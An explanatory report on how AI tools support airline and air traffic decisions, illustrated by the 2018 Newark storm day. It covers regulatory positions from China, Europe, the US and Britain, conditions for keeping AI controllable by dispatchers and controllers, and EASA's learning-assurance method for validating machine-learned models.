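# Safe and controllable AI in civil aviation operations

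## What decisions does AI support in airline and air traffic operations?

Airlines and air traffic control organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) software to help people on the ground plan flights, keep aircraft safely apart and repair disrupted schedules. Its five main uses are tracking the state of an operation, re-planning after a disruption, scheduling crews, preparing the release of a flight, and advising on air traffic. Flight-control software on board the aircraft is a separate field with its own rules.

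A bad recommendation does far more harm in some of these uses than in others. A poor delay forecast may cost an airline some money, while poor advice to a controller can bring two aircraft too close together within a minute or two. How much checking an AI system needs, and how much control a person must keep over it, therefore depends on the decision it supports. A day of thunderstorms at a busy airport involves nearly all of these decisions.

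### A storm day at Newark

On 3 July 2018, isolated thunderstorms formed near Newark, a hub airport in the most congested airspace in the United States. *Impact-Based Decision Support Services for the National Airspace System* (Struckmann, Eckert and Bieger, 2019) describes the day hour by hour. Struckmann, Eckert and Bieger are weather service meteorologists who work with the national Command Center of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA regulates US aviation and runs its air traffic control.

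Traffic flow managers make the first decisions on such a day, balancing the number of flights against the capacity of airspace and airports. They start the evening before. A training module from MetEd, a teaching site for meteorologists, describes a 7 p.m. call on which the Command Center, the regional control centres and the airlines hear that storms are possible the next afternoon. On the day itself, the planners hold a webinar every two hours, normally from 7:15 a.m. to 9:15 p.m., under the FAA's *Section 21. Operations Plan*. They also agree on "IF, THEN" triggers, each tying a specific event to a specific restriction, so they have less to discuss when the weather arrives.

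Their main tool is the ground delay programme, which holds aircraft at their departure airports so they do not have to circle near their destination. According to the FAA's *ENR 1.9 Air Traffic Flow Management and Airspace Management*, the Command Center gives each flight an arrival slot and subtracts the estimated flying time to get a departure time. A flight with a 3 p.m. slot and two hours to fly leaves at about 1 p.m.

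At Newark, the Command Center started such a programme at noon, local time, only because too many flights were due. The first storm cell developed at 12:35. By 1:30 aircraft were holding in the airspace of three regional centres, and at 1:45 they began to divert. Seventy-nine flights diverted, at an estimated cost of $8,000 each. A ground stop, which is an order that keeps all flights of a given description on the ground, began at 4 p.m., and the diverted flights began to recover at 5 p.m.

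The Command Center has final approval of any traffic management measure that affects more than one facility, under FAA's *Section 2. Organizational Responsibilities*, while local units may adjust the flow inside their own area. A local unit may also order a ground stop on its own if it expects the problem to last no more than 30 minutes, according to FAA's *Section 13. Ground Stop(s)*. Aircraft hold and divert if managers restrict traffic too little, but too much restriction delays flights on the ground unnecessarily, such as when a forecast storm doesn't arrive.

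Each flight to Newark also needed a dispatch release, the formal decision that it may depart as planned. The dispatcher, who plans the flight from the ground, settles the route, the alternate airport and the fuel in the last hours before departure. Akhtar, a licensed dispatcher, estimates in the preprint *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Airline Operational Control Centers* that one dispatcher may be following ten to twenty flights at once. In the United States, the dispatcher and the captain share legal responsibility for the release, and both must believe that the flight is safe before they sign (eCFR, *§ 121.663 Responsibility for dispatch release*). After take-off, the dispatcher keeps monitoring the flight and must cancel it or release it on a new plan if it cannot continue safely (Code of Federal Regulations, *§ 121.533 Responsibility for operational control*, 2014).

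The main risk here is loading too little fuel. Any flight that reached the New York area at 1:45 p.m. after more than seventy minutes in the air had taken off before the first storm cell formed. Its dispatcher had to choose the fuel load from a forecast alone, and the 7 a.m. forecast showed only medium storm coverage for the afternoon.

According to AirlineGeeks' *Airline Dispatchers*, the captain has full authority over the aircraft once the flight is under way. In a holding pattern, the remaining fuel limits how long the captain can wait before diverting, often to well under an hour. A captain who leaves early may divert unnecessarily, but one who leaves late starts to use the fuel meant for reaching the alternate airport.

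The seventy-nine diversions also left their crews in the wrong place with their duty hours running. Crew schedulers build rosters weeks ahead, but on a storm day they may have an hour to find a replacement pilot. They cannot extend a crew's duty period on their own authority. According to FAA training slides, any extension requires both unforeseen operational circumstances and the captain's agreement. *Title 14 CFR Part 117 Flight Duty Period and Flight Time Limitation* (2026), an FAA notice to its inspectors, gives the example of an airline that failed to check reports of a severe storm. The storm was unforeseen, but the failure to foresee it was within the airline's control, so the airline must take corrective action within 30 days. On that reading, better forecasting tools leave fewer events that an airline can treat as beyond its control.

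A wrong decision by the scheduler can assign a flight to a crew that is over its permitted hours, or to one that is within them but tired. A check of hours will not detect the tired crew. FAA (2012) guidance therefore makes fitness for duty a joint responsibility. If a pilot has reported being too fatigued to fly safely, the airline may not assign the pilot a flight, and the pilot may not accept one.

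An airline's operations control centre coordinates all of this. It monitors the day's flights and changes the plan when something goes wrong. Fogaça, Henriqson and colleagues (2022), in *Airline Disruption Management*, studied the centre at a major Brazilian airline. They explain that an operations control manager (they write "operations controller") usually makes the central decisions and relies on specialist desks for dispatch, maintenance, crews and customers. The manager may delay or cancel a flight, or swap one aircraft for another. On short domestic routes, an aircraft often spends only 30 to 60 minutes at the gate, and the manager has to decide within that time.

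Managers under this pressure tend to deal with aircraft first, then crews, then passengers, and to accept the first workable plan they find, according to *Disruption Management in Airline Operations* (2025). The order matters because the parts depend on one another. In the standard example, given in *Integrated Airline Fleet and Crew Recovery through Local Search* (2025), a delay that suits the aircraft may push its crew past the maximum duty hours. A poor plan usually causes delays that spread through the network for the rest of the day, and at worst it includes a flight that should not be operated.

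The last person to handle each arrival is the air traffic controller, whose first task is to prevent collisions by keeping aircraft a required minimum distance apart, known as separation. Under radar, the minimum is typically 3 nautical miles near airports and 5 en route, though the FAA's *Section 5. Radar Separation* lists many exceptions. Two jets flying straight toward each other, each at 480 knots, would close a gap of 5 nautical miles in about 19 seconds.

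Controllers already use software that predicts where aircraft will be. *Tactical Controller Tool (TCT)*, an entry in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary, distinguishes planning tools that look up to 20 or 30 minutes ahead, tactical tools that look five to eight minutes ahead, and a last alert one or two minutes before a loss of separation, when two aircraft come closer than the required minimum. These tools mostly project known tracks and flight plans forward, which doesn't require machine learning. The controller decides what to do and gives the instruction. A wrong instruction can cause a loss of separation, and the aircraft can collide if nobody corrects it.

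### Four kinds of AI

People in the industry use the word "AI" for several quite different techniques, and each goes wrong in its own way.

A prediction model estimates an unknown value, such as a flight's delay. Engineers train it on many past flights with their weather, traffic and eventual delay, adjusting its internal weights until its estimates fit. Akhtar reviews models that predict late arrivals, airborne holding and fuel burn. The best delay models in one comparison reached an accuracy of about 0.90. However, researchers have tested such models mainly on historical data, and little published work shows how dispatchers use them when releasing flights. A typical failure is a confident estimate for a situation that the training examples hardly covered.

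An optimiser searches for the cheapest plan that obeys a set of rules. Mathematically, it minimises a cost c(x) over all plans x in a permitted set F, which contains the plans that satisfy every hard constraint. A hard constraint is a rule that no plan may break. *Sparse-Dense Flight Copy-Based Interactive Mechanism for Airline Integrated Recovery* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from aircraft routing. An aircraft may fly only the flights it is able to perform. Each flight must leave from the airport where the previous one ended, after a minimum time on the ground. The route must include any maintenance that is due.

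The alternative is to write a rule as a penalty inside the cost, but this matters for safety because the optimiser can then trade the rule against money. If exceeding a crew's duty limit adds $5,000 to a plan's cost, the optimiser will exceed the limit whenever doing so saves more than $5,000. A hard constraint forbids this however large the saving. However, hard constraints cover only the rules that someone has written into the model. The model of Lin and colleagues covers flights, aircraft and passengers but not crews, so a plan that meets all its constraints could still need a crew that has run out of hours. An airline would have to check for that separately.

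Optimisers are also limited by the size of the problem. If each of 121 flights could leave at any of 20 times, the number of possible timetables would have 158 digits, even without counting aircraft assignments. Lin and colleagues split the search between a coarse timetable and a fine one, using each to correct the other. Their method cut computing time by over 68% on cases with 121 flights, and found good plans for 372 flights where the conventional method found none.

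Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. A program takes actions in a simulator, receives a numerical reward for the result, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that earned more. It can learn a strategy for situations that unfold step by step, such as steering several aircraft around a storm, and once trained it produces answers quickly. But its designers have to express everything they care about in the reward, which raises the same problem as the $5,000 penalty. The learned strategy is also reliable only to the extent that the simulator resembles real traffic.

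Large language models are trained on vast amounts of text to continue a passage plausibly, so they can summarise documents and answer questions in ordinary language. In operations, an obvious use is to help dispatchers with the many notices about closed runways and broken equipment they must read for each flight. However, the models can produce false statements as fluently as true ones.

In 2026 these techniques are at different stages of use. Airlines have long used optimisers to build crew and fleet schedules in advance, but recovery on the day still depends heavily on manual work and experience. The FAA uses machine learning to look for warning signs in safety data, some of it supplied by more than 200 operators. FAA's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Aviation Safety and Efficiency* (2026) describes the agency's internal platform, which includes "Ask ASIP", a language-model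 assistant that analysts use to query the data. This work informs safety policy and does not direct flights. Closer to live traffic, the FAA is rolling out SMART, an AI tool for traffic planning. Reinforcement learning for separation or recovery is still largely limited to simulation and trials. For language models that sort notices for dispatchers, Akhtar found mostly industry commentary and little independent evaluation. It is harder to establish what individual airlines use, because their systems differ and are proprietary.

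Systems that use the same technique can have different degrees of control. The same optimiser might offer a manager three plans or carry one out without the manager's instruction. The European regulator reflects this difference in its levels of AI, which range from assistance through human-AI teaming to advanced automation.

### Situational awareness

Everyone in the Newark story needed to know what was going on before deciding anything. This is called situational awareness. The engineer Mica Endsley gave it its standard definition in 1995, with three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next.

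At 12:35 p.m., perception meant seeing a storm cell on the radar near Newark. Understanding meant realising that the storm would reduce the number of aircraft the airport could accept, when too many were already on the way. Projection meant foreseeing that within the hour aircraft would be holding, and that some would not have enough fuel to wait. An error at a lower level leads to errors at the higher levels, because people cannot project the effect of a storm they have not noticed.

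AI can help at each level by gathering scattered data, flagging an unusual combination or forecasting. It can also give a person a projection without an understanding of what produced it. A dispatcher who sees "expected holding: 12 minutes" but does not know which weather forecast the figure is based on has no good way to tell when it is out of date. As Akhtar points out, dispatchers, crew schedulers and managers also each know part of the situation, and they have to reconcile what they know.

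### Hazards and the safety management system

Aviation has a common method for deciding which errors matter most. A hazard is a condition that could cause or contribute to an accident or incident. Its risk combines how bad the consequence would be (severity) with how probable that consequence is (likelihood). The safety manual of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, suggests five grades of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, and five of likelihood, from extremely improbable to frequent.

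When a storm cell forms after arriving flights have taken off, the hazard is an unexpected loss of landing capacity, and the severe consequence is an aircraft running low on fuel while holding. Reserve fuel and alternate airports keep the likelihood small. If an airline adopts a model that predicts holding times, its dispatchers might begin to plan less extra fuel because the predictions are usually good. The severity would stay the same, but the likelihood would change because it would depend partly on the model. An error in a shared model can affect every flight bound for the same airport that afternoon, whereas a dispatcher's misjudgement affects only a handful.

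ICAO's standards oblige states to require a safety management system from international airlines and air traffic service providers. Such a system has four parts: a safety policy that names who is accountable; safety risk management, which identifies hazards and reduces their risks; safety assurance, which checks whether those measures work in practice; and staff training and the sharing of lessons. An AI tool can support this system by finding patterns in reports, but the organisation must also manage the tool's own risks under the same system because, as the FAA observes in its 2026 paper, AI systems deployed for safety "themselves become safety-critical components".

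The table applies this reasoning to the five uses. The worst credible outcome is the most severe result that could realistically follow if an error passed every later check. In all five uses, an error usually causes delay or expense.

| Use of AI | Time horizon | Worst credible outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Following the state of the operation | Minutes to hours | Staff miss a developing danger, such as a flight running short of fuel |
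| Disruption recovery | Minutes to about two days | A flight operates with overdue maintenance or a crew past its duty limit |
| Crew scheduling | Weeks for rosters, about an hour for a replacement on the day | A fatigued crew makes a serious error in flight |
| Preparing the dispatch release | Hours before departure, then until landing | An aircraft has too little fuel to reach a safe airport |
| Advising on air traffic | Hours to a day for traffic flow, 1 to 30 minutes for separation | An overloaded sector, or a loss of separation that ends in a collision |

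## What does "safe and controllable" require?

"Safe and controllable" is one of eight principles in a policy on "AI + civil aviation" that the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) issued at the end of 2025. GMT8 Press' *Civil Aviation Administration* (2025) lists the other seven in English, and they concern the spread of the technology: innovation, demand, useful applications, groundwork, breakthroughs in key areas, planning and coordination. An airline needs a more exact definition to apply the phrase to a particular tool, and texts from Europe, the United States and Britain provide parts of one.

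### The Chinese opinions

The Chinese phrase is 安全可控 (*anquan kekong*). *Anquan* means both safety and security, and Chinese technology policy has long used the phrase for equipment that does not leave the country dependent on foreign suppliers. People in aviation are more likely to take it to mean that nobody gets hurt and that a person can stop the machine. These two meanings can conflict. In *“人工智能+民航”迈向规模化落地*, a 2026 report in the Chinese newspaper Economic Daily (经济日报), the chairman of the state-owned aviation IT company TravelSky describes protecting the architecture, data and algorithms of its systems. The company also wants software agents that let those systems repair, evolve and strengthen themselves. Such agents may help against attackers, but a dispatcher will find it harder to predict a system that keeps changing.

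The policy's formal name is "implementation opinions". Seetao's *Opinions on the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence and Civil Aviation* (2025) dates them to 19 November 2025, while *China Issued Opinions on Promoting “AI+ Civil Aviation”*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, gives 5 December. These are probably the signing and publication dates. The opinions cover six areas (safety, operations, travel, logistics, supervision, and planning and construction), and an appendix describes 42 applications. According to GMT8 Press' *CAAC*, the regulator considered how mature these applications were in practice.

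One of the 42 is a cargo-loading tool that takes in bookings, schedule changes, weights and the aircraft's load limits. Seetao reports that it can recompute the allocation within 30 seconds of a change. Weight affects both balance and fuel, so a late change matters to a dispatcher who has already planned the flight. Seetao also describes the tool's benefit to revenue, but doesn't mention any step at which a person approves the new plan.

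CAAC has also named uses in airline operations. At an industry conference in September 2026, the regulator said that algorithms should improve crew scheduling and the adjustment of flights during the day, according to *视频丨中国民航局：推动人工智能规模化落地、常态化应用* (2026) from the state broadcaster CCTV (央视新闻). Adjusting flights during the day includes disruption recovery. An action plan that CAAC and four other Chinese transport bodies issued in June 2026 is relevant to release decisions. It encourages developers to build large aviation-specific models for route planning, flight scheduling, dispatch decisions and crew scheduling, according to 每日经济新闻's *交通运输部等：围绕航线规划等核心任务 鼓励开发民航垂域大模型* (2026).

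On air traffic control, the opinions list airspace management among the areas that need better data, and CAAC wants to remove the data barriers between airports, airlines and controllers. The transport ministry's guidance, *“人工智能+交通运输”典型应用场景建设指引（第一批）*, comes closer to the task of keeping aircraft separated, as it supports AI that resolves conflicts between low-flying aircraft in real time. Its aviation chapter otherwise covers airports and passengers, and leaves out dispatch and crew scheduling.

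These statements describe what AI should do for each task in much more detail than who decides. Han Jun, CAAC's deputy head, gave the clearest indication of who decides at the September conference, saying that AI in aviation is meant to fix weaknesses, build abilities and strengthen defences, not to replace people.

Under the opinions, AI should be part of the work in all six areas by 2027, with first results in datasets, computing platforms and industry models. By 2030, its use should be broad and deep, and systems for AI governance and safety assurance should be gradually improving. The first target for adoption therefore comes three years before the target for governance. But CAAC plans to set standards in the meantime for data governance, algorithm interfaces, performance, testing and certification, and to try them out in pilot programmes. A separate plan from CAAC and the National Data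 Administration aims to have basic data rules largely in place by 2027.

Until the new standards exist, ordinary aviation rules provide most of the protection. 交通运输部's *大型飞机公共航空运输承运人运行合格审定规则* (2024), the transport ministry's regulation for airlines that fly large aircraft, covers crew duty limits, dispatchers' qualifications and working hours, and dispatch and release. A Chinese airline that lets a model draft its rosters must still keep every crew within the duty limits. 交通运输部's *民用航空安全管理规定* (2025), on safety management, has applied to aviation businesses in China since 1 July 2026.

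### Europe grades the division of authority

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) offers the most detailed account of what a person should still control. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) sets out four levels of AI. Level 0 covers systems that gather and analyse information but have no direct user and no link to a decision. EASA's March 2024 concept paper divides the other three levels into six sublevels, according to what the system does and how much authority the person keeps.

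| Level | What the system does | Authority the person keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | Helps a person gather and analyse information | Full |
| 1B, assistance | Helps a person choose a decision or action | Full |
| 2A, cooperation | Carries out decisions under the person's direction, with a fixed division of tasks | Full |
| 2B, collaboration | Decides and acts under supervision, and can trade tasks with the person as the situation changes | Partial |
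| 3A, safeguarded automation | Decides and acts, and alerts the person when needed | Limited |
| 3B, unsupervised automation | Decides and acts without supervision | None |

The scale does not measure danger. A Level 1B tool that suggests headings to a controller could contribute to a collision, while a Level 3B tool that assigns seats to rebooked passengers could not. EASA therefore wants the amount of evidence to increase with both the safety risk and how much people rely on the system. A tool needs qualification, which is formal evidence that it can be trusted for its task, if people rely on its output without fully and independently verifying it, but may not need it otherwise.

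The outcome therefore depends on how well the human checks the advice, and EASA warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It suggests that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. This matters on a storm day, when a dispatcher must check more advice in less time.

None of this is binding in its own right yet. The concept papers are guidance, and the third issue, which EASA published in June 2026, is still a proposal. The detailed specifications that EASA put forward in November 2025 in response to the EU's AI Act are also still a proposal.

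### American principles and a federal order

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out seven principles. The agency intends to work within the existing aviation system, consider both the safety of AI and its use to improve safety, avoid personifying AI, distinguish "learned" AI, which is fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use, proceed incrementally, match the rigour of its checks to the risk, and use industry standards.

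Two of these bear directly on control. Avoiding personification means treating AI as a tool, because language that makes it sound like a colleague can blur the responsibility of the people who design and use it. EASA, by contrast, writes of "human-AI teaming". If a tool and a dispatcher form a "team" and the flight runs short of fuel, it may be less obvious who should have noticed. EASA could reply that the term describes how tasks pass between people and AI. Its own questions for regulators include who remains responsible.

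The other principle distinguishes a learned system, which stops training before it enters service, from a learning system, which keeps changing in use. An airline can test a learned system and know that the same version will run tomorrow, but a learning system may have changed since its last test, so it needs more demanding assurance. TravelSky's planned self-evolving systems would need that assurance if the changes affected operational advice.

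The roadmap is a plan and creates no duties for airlines. The FAA's 2026 follow-up paper, which covers the agency's own use of AI, creates none either.

Federal agencies, including the FAA, must follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It defines AI as high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must presume that certain uses are high-impact, including safety-critical functions of traffic control systems. The definition applies whether or not a person oversees the decision, so an agency cannot avoid its duties simply by having someone approve the AI's output.

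Once a use counts as high-impact, the agency must test the system before deployment, under conditions like those it will operate in, and write an impact assessment. During use, it must monitor performance, train the operators, and provide human oversight with a suitable fail-safe. It must also give people affected by a decision a way to appeal where appropriate, and seek feedback from users and the public. Agencies had a year to put these practices in place. They must stop using a high-impact system that does not comply, unless their chief AI officer grants a written waiver for a specific reason, such as a finding that the requirement would increase the overall risk.

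M-25-21 does not apply to airlines. It covers a traffic planning tool at the FAA's Command Center but not a similar tool on an airline's dispatch desk, even if both produce recommendations for the same flight.

### Britain and the pilots

Britain is at an earlier stage. The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) published its strategy, *CAA's Response to Emerging AI-Enabled Automation*, in November 2024. It has two programmes for 2026/27. One maps where the industry uses AI, how quickly use is growing and where it creates new risks. The other examines how AI fits under existing aviation rules, other British regulators' powers and foreign approaches, and looks for gaps and overlaps. The CAA has also published consumer principles under which decisions that affect passengers should remain open to challenge, so control also concerns people outside the control room. For example, a passenger whom a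 recovery tool has moved to a next-day flight cannot veto the plan, but may still need someone to review it.

Pilots, represented by the European Cockpit Association (ECA) in Europe and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) worldwide, take the firmest position. In *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025), the two associations say that AI must support pilots, not replace them, and that humans must keep "full control and accountability in all operations". They also call for explainable systems, trust that matches a system's real reliability, and training that preserves core skills.

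Taken literally, "full control in all operations" would rule out everything above Level 2A on the European scale. Aviation already makes one well-known exception to full control. When an airliner's collision avoidance system orders a climb or descent, international procedures require the pilots to follow it even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Regulators accepted this because seconds matter and because the system had undergone extensive testing for one narrow task. Neither reason applies to a rerouting tool, which usually has minutes to spare and whose task involves weather, fuel, traffic and cost together. The pilots' associations have an obvious interest in keeping pilots' jobs, but their argument that a captain who is accountable for a flight needs the power to refuse a plan for it doesn't depend on that interest.

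### Agreement, disagreement and legal force

| Text | Position on human control | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese opinions | "Safe and controllable" as a general principle | Policy guidance |
| Chinese airline and safety regulations | Duties for airlines and their staff, whatever tools they use | Binding on the organisations they cover |
| EASA levels and proposed specifications | Authority divided by level, with evidence to match risk and reliance | Guidance and a proposal |
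| FAA roadmap | AI as a tool, with people responsible | Plan |
| M-25-21 | Oversight, training and a fail-safe for high-impact uses | Binding on federal agencies, but not on airlines |
| UK programmes for 2026/27 | Still mapping uses and clarifying the rules | Work plan |
| ECA and IFALPA paper | Full human control in all operations | Position of pilots' associations |

CAAC, EASA, the FAA and the pilots all want AI to enter aviation without lowering its safety standards, and they see a continuing role for people. They disagree about how much authority a system may ever have. EASA leaves room for unsupervised automation, at least in principle, while the pilots reject it. EASA's scale classifies AI by what the person does, whereas M-25-21 classifies it by what the decision affects.

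These texts give an airline dispatcher little direct help. Those written specifically about AI mostly do not bind airlines, and the rules that do bind airlines assign responsibility without explaining how the responsible person can stay in charge of a machine. Making someone responsible for a machine they cannot control in practice establishes who is to blame after an accident but does little to prevent one.

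### Six conditions of controllability

An AI system is controllable if a responsible person can, in practice, understand, refuse, correct or stop it in time. This requires six conditions that an airline or regulator can test. All six must be met, because a good result on one does not make up for failure on another. For example, having ten minutes to decide is of little use to a dispatcher who cannot tell what the system's advice is based on.

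The person must have the authority to refuse the AI's advice. A written procedure should name who may do so, but daily practice matters as much. If accepting takes one click and refusing takes a form and a call to a manager, busy staff will refuse less often than they should. A tester can time both actions and ask whether anyone has suffered for a refusal that turned out to be unnecessary. The American fatigue rule is a useful model because it binds the airline as well as the pilot.

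A person has enough information when they can judge the advice. For a new route, a dispatcher needs to know at least how old the weather forecast is, how much fuel is expected on arrival, why the route changed and which of the tool's limits apply that day. The test is to give dispatchers realistic cases, some with an outdated forecast or a missing closure notice, and ask them why the tool chose its route and what would change that choice. Their satisfaction with the explanation is weaker evidence, because people can find a wrong explanation convincing.

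Time can be written as an inequality:

t(notice) + t(understand) + t(decide) + t(act) < t(available)

The time available to check advice runs from when it appears until its effects can no longer be reversed. The check should fit within that time even when people respond slowly in a busy hour, since an average would hide the cases that matter. Two jets flying head-on may leave 19 seconds, in which a person can do very little checking. If the time is too short, the designers have to make the warning come earlier or show before the system is used that it is safe without the check.

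The number of decisions matters too. Suppose a dispatcher is following twenty flights, the upper end of Akhtar's estimate, and a tool proposes two changes per flight per hour. If a proper check takes 90 seconds, the forty checks would take the whole hour and leave the dispatcher no time for anything else, although each check looks manageable on its own.

Skills fade when people stop using them. To test for this, an airline can have its staff replan a difficult day without the tool and compare the results with a baseline. It needs to measure that baseline before introducing the tool, because afterwards everyone's skills may have been affected. Industry experts quoted by 经济日报 say that introducing AI reorganises work and job duties, and that few people understand both aviation and AI. An airline that drops manual planning from a job may also lose the staff who could tell when the tool was wrong.

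A fallback is a tested way of continuing the operation without the AI system, and it should cope with the hardest day staff might need it. The airline can switch the tool off during a simulated storm and count how many flights the dispatchers handle safely. If they manage 60 flights and the plan has 100, the airline needs more staff, another tool or a rule for cutting the schedule. A fallback that worked when the tool was new may fail two years later if the airline has since cut dispatch desks.

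The last condition is a record of the system's advice and how people responded to it. It should include the system version, the data it used, what the screen showed, when the person answered, what they chose and why, and how the flight turned out. An acceptance rate alone is hard to interpret. If dispatchers accept 99% of the proposals, the tool may be excellent or they may have stopped checking it. Investigators can tell which only if they know which proposals were wrong, so an airline also needs cases with known errors. The evidence on how well people find such errors is a reason to test whether dispatchers catch them.

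### One rerouting tool in three configurations

The same software can need very different safeguards depending on how an airline sets it up. One example is a tool that helps a dispatcher when storms block the planned route of a flight already in the air. It uses the weather forecast, traffic data and fuel data to search for another route to the destination.

In its first configuration, the tool shows the storms, the available routes and the estimated fuel for each. In the second, it recommends one route. In the third, if the dispatcher does not object within two minutes, it sends the new route to the captain and a request to air traffic control.

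| Requirement | Displays | Recommends | Acts unless vetoed |
|---|---|---|---|
| European level | 1A | 1B, or 2A if it also sends the route that the dispatcher accepts | 2B, or 3A if the dispatcher looks only when alerted |
| Authority | The dispatcher is free to ignore it | Refusing is as easy as accepting | One action stops a change, another switches the tool off |
| Information | Source and age of the data | Also the reason, the alternatives and the main risk | Also what the tool will do, and when |
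| Time | Enough to read the display before deciding | Enough to check each proposal in a busy hour | A veto window longer than slow responses, even when several changes arrive together |
| Skill | Knowing the limits of the data | Practice in choosing routes unaided | Practice in spotting and reversing a bad change as well |
| Fallback | Ordinary weather and fuel tools | Manual replanning with enough staff | An automatic stop, and a way to withdraw a route already sent |
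| Record | What the screen showed | Also the advice, response and reason | Also every action, veto and expired window |

Even the first configuration can mislead the dispatcher. If the tool omits a usable route or colours an old forecast green, it narrows the dispatcher's choice without recommending anything. But the dispatcher still has to form a plan, and can compare the display with other sources while doing so.

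When a tool recommends a route, the dispatcher checks a plan instead of making one. The dispatcher can verify that the route avoids the storm, obeys the airspace restrictions and leaves enough fuel, which matter most for safety. Verifying that no better route exists is much harder. An airline could therefore rely on the dispatcher's check for safety, provided the check is complete and independent, and accept that some recommended routes will cost more than necessary. If the check uses the same fuel estimate as the tool, it isn't independent, and by EASA's reasoning the tool needs stronger evidence of its own.

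With a veto, silence counts as consent, so the tool cannot distinguish a dispatcher who has checked the route and agrees from one who is on the telephone. The captain can still decline the new route and the controller can withhold clearance, but neither fully replaces the missing check. Both may assume that the dispatcher has approved the change, and the controller does not normally know how much fuel is on board. In the United States, a change that affected the release would also conflict with the dispatcher's legal responsibility for it, which does not pass to the tool when a timer expires.

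The timer is least effective during storms, when the tool is most useful. Storms tend to affect many flights at once, so proposals arrive in groups. Suppose three arrive together, each with the two-minute window, and a proper check takes 90 seconds. The dispatcher finishes the first check in time. The second would end after three minutes, but the tool sends both remaining routes after two, before the dispatcher has finished checking the second or opened the third. With the same settings, a system that operates at Level 2B under supervision on a quiet day sends two of these three routes unsupervised.

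An airline could respond by starting the timer only when the dispatcher opens a proposal, or by having the tool go back to only making recommendations whenever more than one proposal is waiting. Both changes give up some speed, but a few more minutes usually make little difference to a flight that is still an hour from the storm. If the flight is about to reach its last turning point before the storm, the tool should immediately alert the dispatcher and the captain and leave the choice of route to them.

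## How can an AI system be shown safe before it is used?

Suppose an airline wants a model that predicts how long each arriving flight will hold near its destination, so that dispatchers can choose how much extra fuel to load. The airline needs evidence that the predictions are good enough before anyone relies on them. Aviation's usual way of producing this evidence doesn't work for a model that has learned from data. EASA has developed the most detailed replacement, though much of it is still in draft.

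### Why tracing the code is not enough

Conventional software assurance starts from written requirements. One requirement for a fuel program might be that planned fuel must never fall below the sum of taxi, trip, contingency, alternate and final reserve fuel. A programmer writes the code for this check, a reviewer links the code to the requirement, and a tester tries cases on both sides of the limit. For more critical software, engineers also check that the tests have executed every line, so that no unexplained code remains. The main standards are DO-178 for software on aircraft and DO-278 for air traffic systems on the ground.

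A neural network could pass this review and still be unsafe. Its code mostly multiplies and adds numbers, so a handful of test flights may execute every line. But its predictions depend on perhaps a million weights set during training, and no engineer can link any one of them to a requirement. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, explains that existing standards rely on people designing the software from their own knowledge, in a form that others can audit, with code that traces back to a function. It contrasts this with machine learning, where the detailed design comes from the data.

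EASA's replacement is called learning assurance. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as all the actions that give enough confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs as required. EASA began with guidance for tools that assist people (Aviation Today, 2021). Learning assurance now appears in EASA's concept papers and in the specifications it proposed in November 2025 in Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07.

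### The European method, step by step

The developer begins with a concept of operations, which describes who will use the system, for which tasks, and how the user and the system divide the work. In the holding example, a dispatcher reads the prediction in the three hours before departure and decides how much fuel to add. The document should also exclude some uses, such as a captain already in a holding pattern using the prediction to decide how long to wait.

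The developer then defines the operating domain, the conditions under which the system is supposed to work. EASA asks for this at two levels. For the whole system, the description might be "arrivals at Newark in all seasons, including thunderstorms". The description for the model is more detailed and gives the range of each input and how often different values occur. The inputs might include the share of nearby airspace covered by storms, the number of arrivals per hour, the runways in use and the age of the forecast. Combinations need particular care because three years of records may contain many busy afternoons, storms and runway closures, but only two afternoons with all three.

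mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on EASA's newest concept paper, reports that the agency treats the operating domain as a "proxy" for traceability. Nobody can show which requirement produced a prediction of 12 minutes. They can show that the flight was within the conditions for which the developer had built and tested the model.

EASA sets objectives for this work but does not prescribe tools. Werner and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center propose a table format for both levels of the domain and tried it on a collision avoidance system. This produced a more detailed description than earlier attempts had, but they caution that their method meets only some of EASA's objectives.

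The hazard assessment covers what happens if the output is wrong, late or missing. If the model predicts 40 minutes of holding and the flight holds for only 10, the aircraft has carried fuel it did not need. If those figures are reversed, the crew may have to divert, and after a further delay they could be short of fuel. The two errors therefore need separate limits. The severity of the worse error helps set the assurance level, which determines how much evidence the developer must produce. For airborne software, the levels run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety.

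Data requirements follow from the domain and the hazard. EASA, quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, expects organisations to trace where their data came from, control its quality, label it where necessary, and keep the training and testing sets independent. If a developer assigns flights to the two sets at random, flights from the same storm will end up in both, and the test will overstate how well the model predicts storms that were not in its training data. Assigning each day's flights to a single set avoids this.

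A model trained on accurate records can still make wrong predictions. On stormy days when traffic managers held many flights on the ground, few aircraft had to hold in the air, so the model may learn that storms cause little airborne holding. If managers restrict traffic less the following summer, the model will predict too little of it.

During training, the developer records the data version, the model design and the settings so that others can reproduce the result. The measure of error should fit the hazard, for example by penalising a missing minute of holding time more than a surplus minute. The weights stay fixed after training. According to EASA's statement in Halldale, the proposal does not permit learning during operations in certified environments. To improve the model, the developer must retrain it offline and introduce the new version through a documented change.

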